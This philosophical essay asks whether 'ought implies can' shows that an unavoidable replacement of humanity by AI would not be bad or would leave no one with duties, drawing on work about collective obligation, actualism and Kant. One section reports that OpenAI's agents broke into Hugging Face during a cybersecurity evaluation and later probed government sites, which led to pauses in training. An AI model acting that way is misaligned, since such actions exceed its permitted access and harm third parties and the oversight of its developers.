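# "Ought Implies Can" and Whether an Unavoidable Replacement of Humanity by AI Could Still Be Bad

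## The argument from "it cannot be stopped" and the steps it skips

"Ought implies can" is the principle in moral philosophy that an agent has a duty to do something only if the agent is able to do it. For example, nobody has a duty to keep a lunch appointment once the last train has gone. Some people reason similarly about the replacement of humanity by AI systems, arguing that because nobody can stop it, there is nothing to object to. Whether that follows depends on what the inability to act removes. It might remove only the duty to act and leave the outcome as bad as before, or it might remove more than that.

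The essay *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, November 2026) reports one version of the thought, which Teslo heard from an unnamed man who builds AI at one of the big laboratories. He told her that once superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives, he can see no option for humanity other than permanent disempowerment. He said this was "not my preferred outcome", but still much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die.

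He ranks outcomes, with something he would have preferred first, then disempowerment, then death. He also makes a claim about ability, that people "cannot stop" superintelligence "at this point". He does not derive either claim from the other, and the two are consistent. The claim about ability covers only superintelligence. Disempowerment depends on a further forecast about what happens next, so someone could accept that superintelligence is unstoppable and reject that forecast.

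Teslo herself doubts that building a technology makes people very good at predicting its effects on society. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) go further and argue that the prominent debates about AI's future are more about the philosophy of how technology changes than about material facts. The premise is therefore open to challenge, but the interesting question for moral philosophy is what would follow if it were true, so we can grant it here.

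### Succession and successionism

AI succession, or replacement, is a future in which AI systems take humanity's place as the beings who hold and shape the world, whether or not humans die out. The laboratory employee's forecast counts as succession even if everyone in it lives a long, comfortable life. Successionism is the view that AI succession would be good, or that people should welcome it. The employee is not a successionist, because he expects succession but would have preferred a different future.

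Teslo uses "successionism" more narrowly, for people who have accepted human extinction. She uses "handoverism" for the more common hope that humans survive while a benevolent AI decides where civilisation goes. The wider definition also counts handoverists as successionists if they think a handover would be good, but not if they think it is only the least terrible option.

In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) objects that journalists apply the term only to people who regard AI as humanity's "rightful heir" and would hand over the world to it even if humanity went extinct. This leaves out a group Torres considers just as dangerous, those who want the world taken over by *transformed* humans who have merged with machines or uploaded their minds to computers. Members of this group often reject AI successionism because they want the digital beings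 of the future to be extensions of themselves, not entities built from scratch. Readers who hear only about AI successionists may conclude that everyone else in Silicon Valley wants the human species to continue.

Torres has a point about the vocabulary, but the further charge, that wanting digital humans in practice means wanting human extinction, is harder to accept as it stands. Torres distinguishes a "coexistence view", on which posthumans arrive and biological humans stay, from a "replacement view", on which posthumans take over and biological humans disappear. Torres argues that coexistence is wholly implausible because humans would be useless to their successors and would use up resources the successors could put to other purposes. That prediction may be right, but people who hold the coexistence view may be wrong about what will happen without wanting humans to disappear.

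The objection leaves uploaded minds as a border case. If a person's uploaded mind is still that person, then in a world run by uploads, humanity still runs the world in a different form. If it is only a copy, the uploads are successors like any other. "It cannot be stopped" applies as easily to uploads as to separate AI systems, but the reasons for calling the outcome bad may well differ between the two.

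### What is bad and what someone must do

An earthquake that buries a village is bad. Before seismology and reinforced concrete, nobody had a duty to prevent it, and nobody did wrong by failing to. "The earthquake was bad" is an evaluative claim, a claim that something is good, bad, better or worse. "Somebody had a duty to prevent it" is a deontic claim, a claim about what someone must, may or must not do. The evaluative claim is true here even though the deontic one is false.

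Philosophers generally treat evaluative and deontic concepts as two families. Soria Ruiz (2022), in *Good and Ought in Argumentation*, puts "good" and "bad" in the evaluative family, and obligations, permissions and prohibitions in the deontic one, along with the words "ought", "must" and "may". Tappolet, in *The normativity of evaluative concepts*, shows that the concepts within each family are closely linked. Anyone who understands "permissible" can use it to define the other deontic terms: an act is forbidden if it is not permissible, and obligatory if not doing it is forbidden. Good, bad and indifferent likewise exclude one another by meaning. The links between the families are looser. G. E. Moore thought that a person must do an act if and only if it is the best one possible. Tappolet comments that this may be true but is certainly not a truism, and that someone could deny it without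 misunderstanding the words.

Rudolf Carnap held that a value statement is a command in misleading grammatical form, so that "killing is bad" means the same as "don't kill". If he was right, "replacement is bad" means something like "don't let humanity be replaced", and a command that nobody can obey looks pointless. That would give some support to the inference from "nobody can prevent it" to "it is not bad". But Carnap's view has trouble with "the earthquake was bad", which makes sense even though it is hard to say what it commands or whom.

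There is also a common account of why inability should matter to deontic judgements but not to judgements of good and bad. *Is Deontic Evaluation Capable of Doing What It Is For?* (Sharadin and van Someren Greve, 2021) reports that many philosophers think the function of deontic judgement is to guide action, whereas "good" and "bad" guide people's thinking about the world. Guidance about action has no use when there is nothing to choose, but a judgement about the world can be accurate whether or not anyone can change it.

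The word "ought" is ambiguous in this argument. Tappolet, following Ralph Wedgwood, distinguishes the "ought" in "Milton ought to be alive" from the "ought" that applies to a particular agent at a particular time and concerns acts the agent is capable of. "Milton ought to be alive" can hold even though nobody can bring him back, and Tappolet doubts that this kind of "ought" is deontic at all. "AI ought not to replace humanity" may mean that things would be better if AI didn't replace humanity, or that some person or government has a duty to prevent it. Showing that nobody can prevent it bears directly on the claim about duty.

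### From what will happen to what is good

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morals move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. Later philosophers turned the complaint into a rule that no moral or evaluative conclusion follows from purely factual premises. John Searle, among others, rejected the rule. He held that "Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars" is enough to show that Jones ought to pay. His example is somewhat persuasive because promising is a practice in which people take on obligations, but "This will happen whatever anyone does" does not describe such a practice.

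The step is easy to see in the case for inevitability that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Sutton has four premises:

- No government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how the world should be run.
- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
- They will not stop at human level.
- Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

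Sutton concludes from four premises that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. Even if all four are true, none of them is about whether the result would be good or bad. Sutton himself says that the outcomes could be either, and he has separate reasons for recommending a positive attitude.

Patel accepted all four premises but was still worried. He compared AI successors to human descendants. A new generation will certainly take over from the present one, but people would be alarmed about handing over power if they had grounds to think the next generation would be Nazis. Even when it is certain that someone will take over, it matters just as much who they are and how well they will behave.

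People who think succession would be bad also need an evaluative premise. "Humans will lose control of the future" is a factual forecast, and it doesn't show that succession would be bad without a reason to think human control is worth having.

Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* describes how the missing premise can go unnoticed. According to Kulveit, successionist arguments often have a modest version, that some form of succession may happen and might even be desirable, and an ambitious version, that the forms likely to arrive if nobody prevents them are good. A speaker can argue for the first and leave listeners believing the second. Most of the essay is about why such ideas spread. Kulveit argues that people who build AI know the risks, want to think well of themselves, and find relief in a story in which their own obsolescence is destined. That may be true, but a comforting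 belief can still be correct, and one commenter on the essay objected that it is bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments.

### Three conclusions from one premise

"There is nothing to object to" can mean at least three different things. Someone who starts from "replacement is unavoidable" might conclude:

1. Nobody has a duty to prevent it.
2. It is not bad.
3. Nobody has reason to mind it.

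None of these follows from unavoidability alone. Each requires a further premise, and the premises are quite different from one another.

The argument that nobody has a duty to prevent replacement relies on the principle that "ought implies can". If a duty requires ability, and nobody is able to prevent replacement, then nobody has a duty to prevent it. This reasoning is valid. Bradley, in *Ought-Implies-Can in Context*, calls the principle intuitive and widely accepted, though he also thinks it is false in many contexts and warns philosophers against relying on it in general. Even if the principle holds without exception, it rules out only duties to do what people cannot do. "The future of AI is already written", an essay published by the AI company Mechanize, says that the only real choice is whether to hasten the automation of the economy or wait for others to begin it. Luke Drago, in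 *Technocalvinism*, sums up the message as "you can't beat them, so you might as well join them", and replies that people can still influence which technologies get developed. Even if they can't, an engineer who cannot prevent full automation can still turn down a job that speeds it up, so "ought implies can" leaves open whether she has a duty to do so.

"Ought implies can" concerns duties, so it does not show that replacement is not bad. That conclusion needs a further premise, something like "an outcome is bad only if a better one was available". This premise has some appeal because "bad" often means "worse than something", and if nothing else could have happened, there may seem to be nothing for the outcome to be worse than. Its plausibility depends on what "available" means. If it means that some agent could have brought about the better outcome, the ancient earthquake is a counterexample,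 since it was bad even though no villager could have prevented it. If it means only that history could have gone differently, the earthquake is a weaker counterexample, because the fault might have held for another century. The second reading is therefore easier to defend, but it requires more than showing that nobody can prevent replacement. A defender has to show that no other future was open at all, which is a much stronger claim than the one the laboratory employee made.

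The best available outcome isn't necessarily good, so people's inability to do better doesn't make an outcome acceptable. The employee, for example, thinks disempowerment is much better than everybody dying, but that doesn't mean he thinks it is good.

The conclusion that nobody has reason to mind requires the premise that a person has reason to mind something only if they can do something about it. People assume something similar when they tell each other not to cry over spilt milk. Sutton comes close to it when he says that people have far more control over their own lives and families than over the long-term future, and had better work towards their local goals. This is sensible advice about where to put one's effort, but it is much more doubtful as a claim about what deserves grief or anger. People mourn parents who died of incurable diseases, and nobody tells them they have made a mistake.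 Their grief may do no good, but that doesn't settle whether the loss merits it.

The absence of a duty to prevent replacement also does not settle whether replacement would be bad. Tappolet observes that evaluative concepts are closely tied to feelings, as is plain from the words "admirable" and "contemptible", while concepts like "obligatory" and "forbidden" are not. If that is right, what people have reason to feel about replacement depends far more on whether it is bad than on whether anybody had a duty to prevent it. Someone could accept "ought implies can", agree that no one is to blame, and still think that humanity had lost something worth mourning.

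So each of the three added premises, about duty, badness and attitudes, needs its own test. All three use the word "cannot", so the testing has to start there. One engineer may be unable to stop the replacement even if a dozen governments acting together could, and stopping it may be possible this year but not in ten years. Until someone specifies who cannot stop what, and from when, it is unclear which duties that inability might cancel.

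## Unavoidable for whom, from when, and in what sense

The claim that replacement is unavoidable can be weak or strong, depending on which agent, date and sense of "cannot" the speaker means. It is quite plausible that, from 2026 on, one laboratory cannot prevent replacement by halting its own work. The claim that no group of people, however large, has ever been able to prevent it is far stronger, and something like it would have to be true to cancel everyone's duties to prevent replacement at once.

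### Ability, opportunity and luck

A strong swimmer a hundred miles from a drowning child can't save her, and neither can someone on the bank who never learned to swim. The first lacks the opportunity and the second lacks the ability, so the "can" in "ought implies can" has to cover both.

The philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji draws finer distinctions. Elzein's *Determinism, "Ought" Implies "Can" and Moral Obligation* sets out Haji's moderate version of the principle, on which a person has a duty to do something only if she has the opportunity, is physically and psychologically able to do it, and has some control over whether she succeeds. A person can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. A golf novice who hits a hole in one was physically able to, but the shot was a fluke and so not under her control. Someone with a phobia of snakes may be psychologically unable to buy one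 as a pet, even though she would reliably succeed if she tried.

A duty to prevent AI from replacing humanity requires control over whether that happens. A lone activist doesn't have this control just because she could, by luck, sit next to a president at dinner and talk him into a worldwide ban. Doubt about success is a weaker excuse than lack of control. Elzein thinks a person who is uncertain to succeed in saving a drowning child may plausibly have a duty to try, even if she could not have a duty to succeed.

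Bassford, in *Ought Implies Can or Could Have*, also calls an act practically possible for an agent if it is possible given the resources the agent now has, including money, technology, institutions and knowledge. This requires more than that the laws of nature allow the act, but it doesn't require that the agent could bring herself to do it. For example, no law of physics prevents governments from closing every advanced chip factory next month, but whether this is practically possible depends on things like inspectors and treaties. Whether governments could bring themselves to do it is a separate question, which Bassford's version of the principle doesn't cover.

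"Unavoidable" might instead mean that earlier causes fix everything that happens, so nobody can ever act otherwise than they do. Elzein shows that if this is true, and "ought implies can" uses "can" in the same sense, nobody ever has a duty that they fail to fulfil. On this reading, replacement is unavoidable only in the sense that every theft is, and thieves violate no duty by stealing. People who say that AI cannot be stopped presumably mean something specific to AI.

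### From "I cannot" to "we cannot"

Suppose several pedestrians see a mugging, and the mugger is stronger than any one of them but not than all of them combined. Each can truthfully say "I can't stop this", but it doesn't follow that they can't stop it together. The same goes for engineers, companies and governments faced with AI succession.

Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, warn that the group said to have the duty must be the same group whose ability is in question. A mismatch is easy to miss because "we" can refer to different groups. An engineer who says "we can't stop this" may be thinking of her colleagues. If she concludes that "we" have no duty to stop it, and by now means humanity, her conclusion doesn't follow, because her premise was only about her colleagues.

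It is less clear whether humanity can have a duty at all. It has no parliament or other procedure for making collective decisions. "Humanity must stop" could mean that each person must, but no single person can. The alternative is that people have this duty only as a group.

In *Global obligations, collective capacities, and 'ought implies can'*, Wringe (2020) defends duties of this kind. His opponents argue that such duties violate "ought implies can", because humanity is not an agent and so cannot do anything. Wringe replies that a prominent version of this argument relies on a formulation of the principle that does not suit groups. People can do something together that none of them does individually. If forty students surround a building, no single student surrounds it, and there need not be a further agent, the student body, that does. A version of the principle suited to such cases would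 require only that the people who ought to do something together can do it together.

On the other side, Collins (2013) argues in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* that only moral agents can have duties to act, and that a group is an agent only if it has enough structure. A state or a company qualifies, but humanity doesn't. Lawford-Smith similarly objects to writers who assign obligations to "humanity" or "the affluent", which lack the features that let an organised body act.

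This seems to leave a gap, because there may be something that only an organised group could do when no such group exists. Collins fills it with "collectivisation duties". Individuals have duties to take steps towards forming a group that can act, and once the group exists, it has the duty to do the thing itself. Her later book *Group Duties* offers a related reading of ordinary talk about unorganised groups. According to Björnsson's summary in *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, saying that such a group has a duty means that each of its members has a "coordination duty". So even if Collins is right that humanity cannot have a duty to stop, the fact that nobody is in a position to stop AI is a reason to form a group that could.

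Aas (2015), in *Distributing Collective Obligation*, takes a position in between. He thinks unorganised groups can have obligations, provided that each member has a duty to be ready to do her part and that this readiness makes it likely enough that the group will act. A member may hold back only if she reasonably doubts that the others will do their part and still stands ready to act in case they do.

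Wringe seems right about the grammar, since people can lift a piano together without first forming an organisation. But the pedestrians can see one another and coordinate within seconds, whereas eight billion people cannot do anything like that without organisations. Aas's condition about likelihood is therefore hard for humanity to meet, and Collins's fallback duty may be the more useful idea for AI. However, that duty requires individuals to take only the steps they can, and the steps open to most citizens are small. Wringe's view also depends on individual action, since he accepts in *Global Collective Obligations, Just International Institutions* that "we" can do nothing unless some particular people do something.

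### Could, but will not

Brennan and Southwood describe a father so lazy that he will almost certainly read the paper in bed on Saturday morning instead of going to his daughter's hockey game. Nothing prevents him from going, and it wouldn't be especially hard, so his attendance is perfectly feasible even though it is very unlikely. They conclude that feasibility is the probability that someone would succeed at something if they tried, not the probability that they will do it.

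People making forecasts about AI often confuse what someone won't do with what they can't do. "Governments will never agree to stop" is a prediction about what governments will do, and a person can be certain of it while still thinking that governments are able to agree.

The political philosopher David Estlund, who in *Utopophobia* defends demanding standards of justice against the complaint that people will never meet them, argues that people can be required to do something even if they are unwilling to do it. If Bill behaves selfishly and pleads that he can't bring himself to do better, his plea does not excuse him. If the same plea also fails for each equally selfish person in a queue behind him, it still fails when the queue contains the whole human race. Selfishness might then be part of human nature, but people would still be required to do better.

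A critic can reply that some unwillingness is inability. Haji counts a severe phobia of water as making a person unable to save a drowning child, and Brennan and Southwood allow that a recovering alcoholic may be unable to have just one glass of wine. These cases are hard for any account, but competition between AI companies doesn't seem to be one of them. An executive who keeps training models because a rival would overtake him has a motive for continuing, perhaps a strong one, but he isn't unable to stop in the way that someone with a severe phobia may be unable to act.

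Even if unwillingness does not cancel a duty, it may change what the duty is. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter give the standard example. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate, the best person for the job, to review a book. The best thing he could do is accept and write the review on time. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it, which is the worst outcome. If he declined, someone less suitable would write an adequate review. Should he accept?

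Possibilists think he should accept, because they hold that a person ought to do whatever belongs to the best course of action open to him, and accepting belongs to that course. Actualists think he should decline, because the outcome would actually be better if he declined than if he accepted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), the two sides can agree on every sense in which he is able to write the review and still disagree about which of the things he can do are relevant options.

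Both views have uncomfortable results. Even if a missing review would lead to a death, possibilism implies that Procrastinate ought to accept, although he would then fail to write the review and someone would die. Possibilists answer that he ought to accept and write, and that *if* he isn't going to write, he ought to decline. On standard versions of actualism, Procrastinate escapes a duty just by being the sort of person who wouldn't carry it out. Actualism can even imply that a murderer ought to kill one person today because he would otherwise freely kill ten tomorrow.

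The blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes a passage in which Jackson and Pargetter, who are actualists, hold that Procrastinate ought to say no, and also that he ought to say yes and then write the review. He can't do both, but he can avoid breaking any duty. If he said yes and wrote the review, it would no longer be true that he would fail to write it, so the reason for saying no would disappear.

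Suppose that humanity could stop AI succession but will not. To make this resemble Procrastinate's case, and to set aside Collins's doubts, imagine a world body able to decide for everyone. Its best option is to agree to a permanent halt and keep to it. Its worst is to agree and then let the halt collapse, so that the most reckless developers carry on in secret. The middle option is to make no agreement and impose what safeguards it can. Suppose also that if the body agreed to a halt, it would later let the halt collapse. A possibilist concludes that it ought to agree, since it could keep the agreement. A standard actualist concludes that it ought to choose the safeguards. On Jackson and Pargetter's version of actualism, it ought not to agree, yet it also ought to agree and comply.

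The body is not free to do as it likes on any of these views. A standard actualist replaces the duty to halt with another duty. She does so because of what would happen, without claiming that a halt is impossible, so she does not rely on "ought implies can".

The comparison fails in one respect, because Procrastinate is predicting his own choices when he predicts that he won't write, while a government that predicts the others will cheat is predicting theirs. Their refusal is part of its circumstances, and if it cannot change their minds, even a possibilist will not count a worldwide halt among its options. So even if humanity merely will not stop, each member alone may be unable to bring about a halt. Aas's second condition is therefore important. Each government may truthfully say that the others will not stop, but it can use this as an excuse only if it would do its own part if they changed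 their minds.

### Avoidable this year, too late in another

In *Beyond Ought-Implies-Can* (2024), Vranas imagines an accountant responsible for getting her company's tax return filed by 5 pm. At 4:55 the computer network crashes, so she can no longer get it filed. If "ought" implies "can", she had a duty at 4:50 that she no longer has at 4:56. Vranas thinks it may still be morally required that someone file the return, even though it is no longer required of her or of anyone else.

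On the usual version of the principle, a person has a duty at a given moment only if she can, at that moment, still fulfil it. Bassford thinks this lets duties disappear too easily. In one of his cases, Savanna promises at 1:00 to meet Emma for dinner at 6:00. At 3:30 she goes to a film, which ends at 5:30, and the restaurant is an hour's drive away. On the usual version, at 5:30 Savanna no longer has a duty to be at dinner. Bassford finds this strange, because Emma has not released her from the promise and no more pressing duty has displaced it.

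Bassford proposes that ought implies *can or could have*. If a person has a duty at a given moment, then either she can fulfill it at that moment or she was able to when she first acquired it. Savanna could have made the dinner at 1:00, so she may still have the duty at 5:30. In another of Bassford's cases, Ron could have repaid his bank loan until a mugger took the money on his way to the bank, so he too may still have his duty. Savanna caused her own inability and Ron didn't, but Bassford thinks this affects how much blame each deserves, not whether they have the duty.

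Defenders of the usual version can reply that Savanna's old duty lapses but she acquires new ones, such as ringing Emma to apologise. This is a good reply because it captures much of what seems right about Bassford's view without positing a duty that nobody can still carry out.

Suppose that governments can prevent AI succession in 2026 but cannot by 2040. On the usual version, nobody in 2040 has a duty to prevent it. On Bassford's version, a minister who acquired the duty in 2026, when she could have fulfilled it, may still have it in 2040 and be failing to fulfil it. An engineer born in 2020 who never had the chance to prevent succession has no such duty on either version. On both versions, if the minister had the duty in 2026 and did nothing, she did wrong. The fact that it is too late by 2040 does not excuse her, and letting it become too late may be part of what she did wrong. Bassford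 restricts his principle to individuals and takes no position on groups, so it would need to be extended before it applied to the governments themselves.

### The pauses of 2026

Recent pauses in training give limited evidence of what AI developers can do. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI paused the training of its latest models again. The company would resume only once it was confident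 of additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026).

These pauses refute the claim that a leading developer cannot stop even for a few weeks, because leading developers have done so. They are much weaker evidence about stopping for good, because a company can survive a short pause but be ruined by one that lasts years. They also involved only one company at a time. Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, September 2026).

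In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Anthropic committed on its own to a different step, letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged to match it. By early October the leading developers had not attempted a joint halt. On Brennan and Southwood's account, the feasibility of a joint halt depends on how likely it would be to succeed if the developers tried, and pauses by single companies are little evidence of that.

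## Why inability is thought to cancel a duty

If nobody can prevent AI from replacing humanity, "ought implies can" rules out a duty to prevent it. Any further conclusions depend on what the principle covers, and anyone who relies on the principle also needs a reason to believe it.

### The principle in symbols

The principle connects an agent, a time and something the agent might bring about:

If O(A, t, p), then C(A, t, p).

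O(A, t, p) means that at time t, agent A ought to make it the case that p. C(A, t, p) means that at time t, A can make it the case that p. The agent and the time t must be the same in both formulas, but p can specify a later time, as in "Adams meets Brown for lunch at noon".

People mostly use the principle in reverse, to get from an inability to the absence of a duty:

If not C(A, t, p), then not O(A, t, p).

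In *I Ought to Reply, So I Can*, Streumer (2018) argues that people have a duty only while they are able to fulfil it, which counts against Bassford's view that some duties outlast the ability to fulfil them. In his example, Adams has promised to meet Brown at noon, half an hour's drive away, but is still at home at 11.45. Streumer thinks Adams's duty to be there at noon ended at 11.30. Those who disagree must still say that it ends at some point, presumably noon, because after noon Adams could keep the appointment only by changing the past. But if he stays at home past 11.30, he can already keep it only by changing the past. Streumer adds that it remains true after 11.30 that Adams ought to have met Brown, that he ought not to have made himself unable to, and that he is to blame.

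The "ought" in the principle is the "ought" of obligation, not the one in "Milton ought to be alive". King, in *‘Ought Implies Can’*, gives the example "Humans should never have existed", which makes sense although nobody can now bring it about. Bradley calls this the ideal "ought" and contrasts it with the deliberative "ought", which concerns which of the available acts an agent should choose. He thinks the principle is true of the deliberative "ought" and false of the ideal one.

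King also notes that philosophers usually apply the principle only to actions, not to emotions or beliefs. Applied this way, it has no direct bearing on whether people ought to grieve over the replacement of humanity.

### What Kant wrote

Philosophers usually credit the principle to Immanuel Kant, but Stern (2004), in *Does ‘Ought’ Imply ‘Can’?*, finds that Kant used it in only a few passages and never argued for it. In one, Kant writes that "duty commands nothing but what we can do".

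Kant's best-known example is a man who claims that he cannot resist his lust. Kant thinks the man would soon admit that he could resist it if he faced hanging for giving in. Kant then imagines a ruler ordering the same man, on pain of death, to give false testimony. The man may not be sure that he would refuse, but he has to admit that he could, and he knows this because he knows that he ought to.

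Kant is reasoning here from a duty to an ability. Stern thinks this is typical of him, and that Kant did not reason from inability to the absence of a duty, as some recent philosophers do. Stern criticizes James Griffin, for example, who rejects utilitarianism partly because he thinks human beings are incapable of the impartiality it demands. On Stern's reading, Kant thought the moral law could not bind us as a command unless we were able to obey it, but he did not think our abilities limit what is right.

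Kahn disagrees in *Some Contemporary Issues about Ought Implies Can*, arguing that for Kant duty logically entails ability, so inability entails the absence of a duty, and nobody can accept one inference and reject the other. Kahn also finds places where Kant reasons from inability to the absence of a duty. For example, Kant calls a duty to love absurd because nobody can love at will.

Kahn seems right about the logic, and the remark about love is hard to read any other way. But the dispute matters less for the replacement of humanity than it might seem, because even on Stern's reading, people are obligated to do only what they can do. People who cannot prevent replacement therefore have no obligation to prevent it. The readings differ over whether preventing it could still be right even though no human could do it. Stern thinks an act can be right in this way as long as it would be a duty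 for some conceivable agent without our limitations.

The man in Kant's example knows that he ought not to lie before he knows how brave he is, and he infers that he is able to refuse. A similar inference, that humanity must be able to prevent its replacement because it has a duty to, is not very persuasive. Whether governments have a duty to stop AI depends partly on whether they can, so they would have to settle the question of ability first.

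### Deliberation, excuses and reasons

One argument for the principle appeals to what people can sensibly deliberate about. Bradley quotes R. M. Hare, who in 1963 imagined being at sea in a gale that was driving him onto the French coast, with no control over whether he landed. He could ask "Shall I land in France?" as a request for a forecast, but not as a question about what to do. Hare thinks that if he cannot deliberate about whether to land, he cannot ask whether he ought to either. The principle would explain this, because if there is no duty to do the impossible, there is nothing to deliberate about.

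Bradley replies by changing the story so that the crew had a plan but nobody can remember it in the chaos of the storm. They know they will land in France, but they can still wonder whether they ought to, meaning whether they had planned to. This seems a fair reply, but it leaves Hare's argument intact for the deliberative "ought". A parliament that knew it could not prevent the replacement of humanity would have no use for debating whether to prevent it, though its members could still ask whether this was how things ought to go.

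David Copp's argument starts from excuses. In his example, Aurelia sees a man drowning, but sharks would attack her before she reached him. Copp thinks her inability is enough to show that she is not morally required to rescue him, and that "ought implies can" explains why.

Stern thinks arguments of this type prove less than they seem to, because judging a person is different from judging an act. It is unfair to blame people for what they can't control, but a moral standard may still have gone unmet even if Aurelia is blameless. The distinction is good, but Copp's example doesn't depend on blame. It sounds wrong to say that Aurelia was required to save the man and failed, even if we add that nobody should hold it against her. Bradley points out that Aurelia, watching from the beach, might still say "I ought to save him, but can't get past the sharks", and express a true thought about what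 would have been best.

Streumer argues from reasons, by which he means considerations that count in favour of an action and that a person should take into account when deciding what to do. He thinks it is clearly false that Jane, an ordinary person alive today, has a reason to travel back in time and prevent the crusades, slavery and the two world wars. A rule that nobody has a reason to do anything that requires time travel would explain this, but not why Jane also has no reason to cross the world in thirty seconds to prevent a plane crash, or to develop medicines against all known diseases by the end of the week. Each of these cases would need a further rule, and there is no obvious place to stop. The simplest explanation of them all is that people have reasons to do only what they can do. Streumer thinks the same argument may show that "ought" implies "can".

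He supports this with a point about deliberation. If Jane did have a reason to prevent those atrocities, the suffering they caused would make it strong enough to outweigh her reasons for doing almost anything else today. Whenever she thought carefully about how to spend her afternoon, she would conclude that she should try to travel back in time. He argues that careful deliberation can't lead to that conclusion.

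Paul Henne and his co-authors object that if Jane somehow became able to prevent slavery and did so, she would be acting for a reason. Streumer accepts this, but it shows only that she would have a reason if she were able. Henne and his co-authors also suggest that having reasons to act depends on being a rational creature with intentions, which would explain why tables and chairs have none. Streumer answers with the example of Kate, who is irreversibly paralysed but thinks and intends as clearly as anyone. It is hard to believe that she has reasons to run, climb and carry things merely because she is rational.

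Ulrike Heuer takes an intermediate position in *Reasons and impossibility* (2010). According to Streumer's *Reasons, impossibility and efficient steps* (2010), Heuer holds that people can have a reason to do something they cannot do, as long as they can take "efficient steps" towards it. Heuer can therefore avoid the absurd cases, since Jane can take no steps towards preventing the crusades. Streumer replies that Heuer's examples don't refute his view, and that her claim is consistent with it on a plausible understanding of "efficient steps".

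If Heuer is right, a government might have a reason to prevent replacement even though it would fail, provided that at least one of its actions counted as an efficient step. It is unclear which actions would count. If replacement will come whatever anyone does, a treaty limiting the size of AI systems may only be a step towards postponing it, even though it looks like a step towards prevention.

The crusades, slavery and the world wars were bad, as the ancient earthquake was, even though Jane can do nothing about them. Streumer's point about deliberation relies on their being bad, because Jane's reason to prevent them would be weighty only if they were very bad.

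### What "implies" means

So far "implies" has meant that a duty entails an ability, so "she ought to" is false whenever "she can" is false. Some philosophers prefer a weaker connection, which would explain why the principle seems so natural and still allow for apparent counterexamples. If they are right, the argument from unavoidability may fail, because inability may no longer show that a claim about duty is false.

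On one such view, "ought" *presupposes* "can", which means that a speaker who says a person ought to do something takes her ability to do it for granted without asserting it. Hare defended this view and compared it to talk of the King of France. If France has no king, the question of whether he is wise does not arise, and neither does the question of whether a person ought to do something she can't do.

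King uses negation to test whether "ought" presupposes "can". Both "My cat is on the mat" and "My cat isn't on the mat" presuppose that I have a cat. If "Taylor is obligated to help his mother" presupposed that he can help her, then "Taylor isn't obligated to help his mother" should presuppose it too. But it doesn't, because someone might say that Taylor isn't obligated precisely because he can't help, since he was in the same accident as his mother and can't get out of bed. King gets the same result from conditionals. "If Taylor ought to help, his sister ought to help too" doesn't presuppose that Taylor can.

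Walter Sinnott-Armstrong holds that "ought", when people use it to give advice, *conversationally implicates* "can", meaning that the speaker suggests "can" without stating it. If I have run out of petrol and you tell me there's a garage around the corner, you suggest that it's open. You could cancel that suggestion without contradicting yourself by adding that it's closed. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks people can cancel "can" in the same way, for example by telling Adams that he still ought to meet Brown but that, since he can't, he ought to call him.

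King replies that in many cases nobody can cancel the implication that the person is able to act. If I tell you to save a drowning child and you answer that the child is fifty miles away, my advice seems false, not merely unhelpful. The same goes for telling you to open a window in a room that has none. Sinnott-Armstrong would say that the adviser withdraws the advice without admitting that it was false. But people also drop advice without comment when it has plainly become false. If I tell you to call the police and you say that a friend already has, I'll probably just ask what else we can do, without announcing that it is no longer true that you ought to call.

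A hearer should also be able to work out an implicature from what the speaker said and the setting. King thinks "can" fails this test too. If Joyce tells Adams that he really ought to meet Brown, he might conclude that she thinks he can still get there. But he might equally conclude that she wants him to take the obligation into account, perhaps by ringing Brown to say he can't come.

King's most persuasive objection applies to both views. Nicole, a teacher, thinks that a quiet student ought to speak up more in class. When she discovers that he is mute, she drops the thought at once because she now believes it was false, and she is mortified that she ever had it. She never voiced the thought, so rules about how people communicate cannot explain her change of mind.

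None of this proves that the principle is true, and King rejects it elsewhere. King's tests show that anyone who uses "ought implies can" to cancel a duty should take "implies" to mean entailment. On Sinnott-Armstrong's view, it could be true that governments ought to prevent the replacement of humanity even if they cannot, although saying so would be useless as advice. The presupposition view is less damaging to the argument because, as Kahn points out, if inability makes "governments ought to" neither true nor false, it is still correct to deny that governments have the duty.

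### Which duties remain

If nobody can prevent AI from eventually replacing humanity, nobody has a duty to prevent it, but people may still have duties to do other things.

A sailor in Hare's position cannot choose whether to land in France, but he can choose whether to take in the sails and whether to hand out the lifejackets. People who cannot prevent replacement may have choices of a similar kind, about at least four things:

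- **When it happens.** Governments that cannot prevent replacement may be able to postpone it, which would give the people then living more years in a world that humans run.
- **How humans are treated.** Replacement as such does not settle whether people are well fed, free to live as they like, or alive at all. If developers can influence how AI systems will treat people, they may have a duty to do so.
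- **What is preserved.** Libraries can copy their collections, and linguists can record languages that few people still speak. They can do this whoever ends up in charge.
- **Whether one hastens it.** A duty not to speed something up requires only the ability to refrain, and few people lack that.

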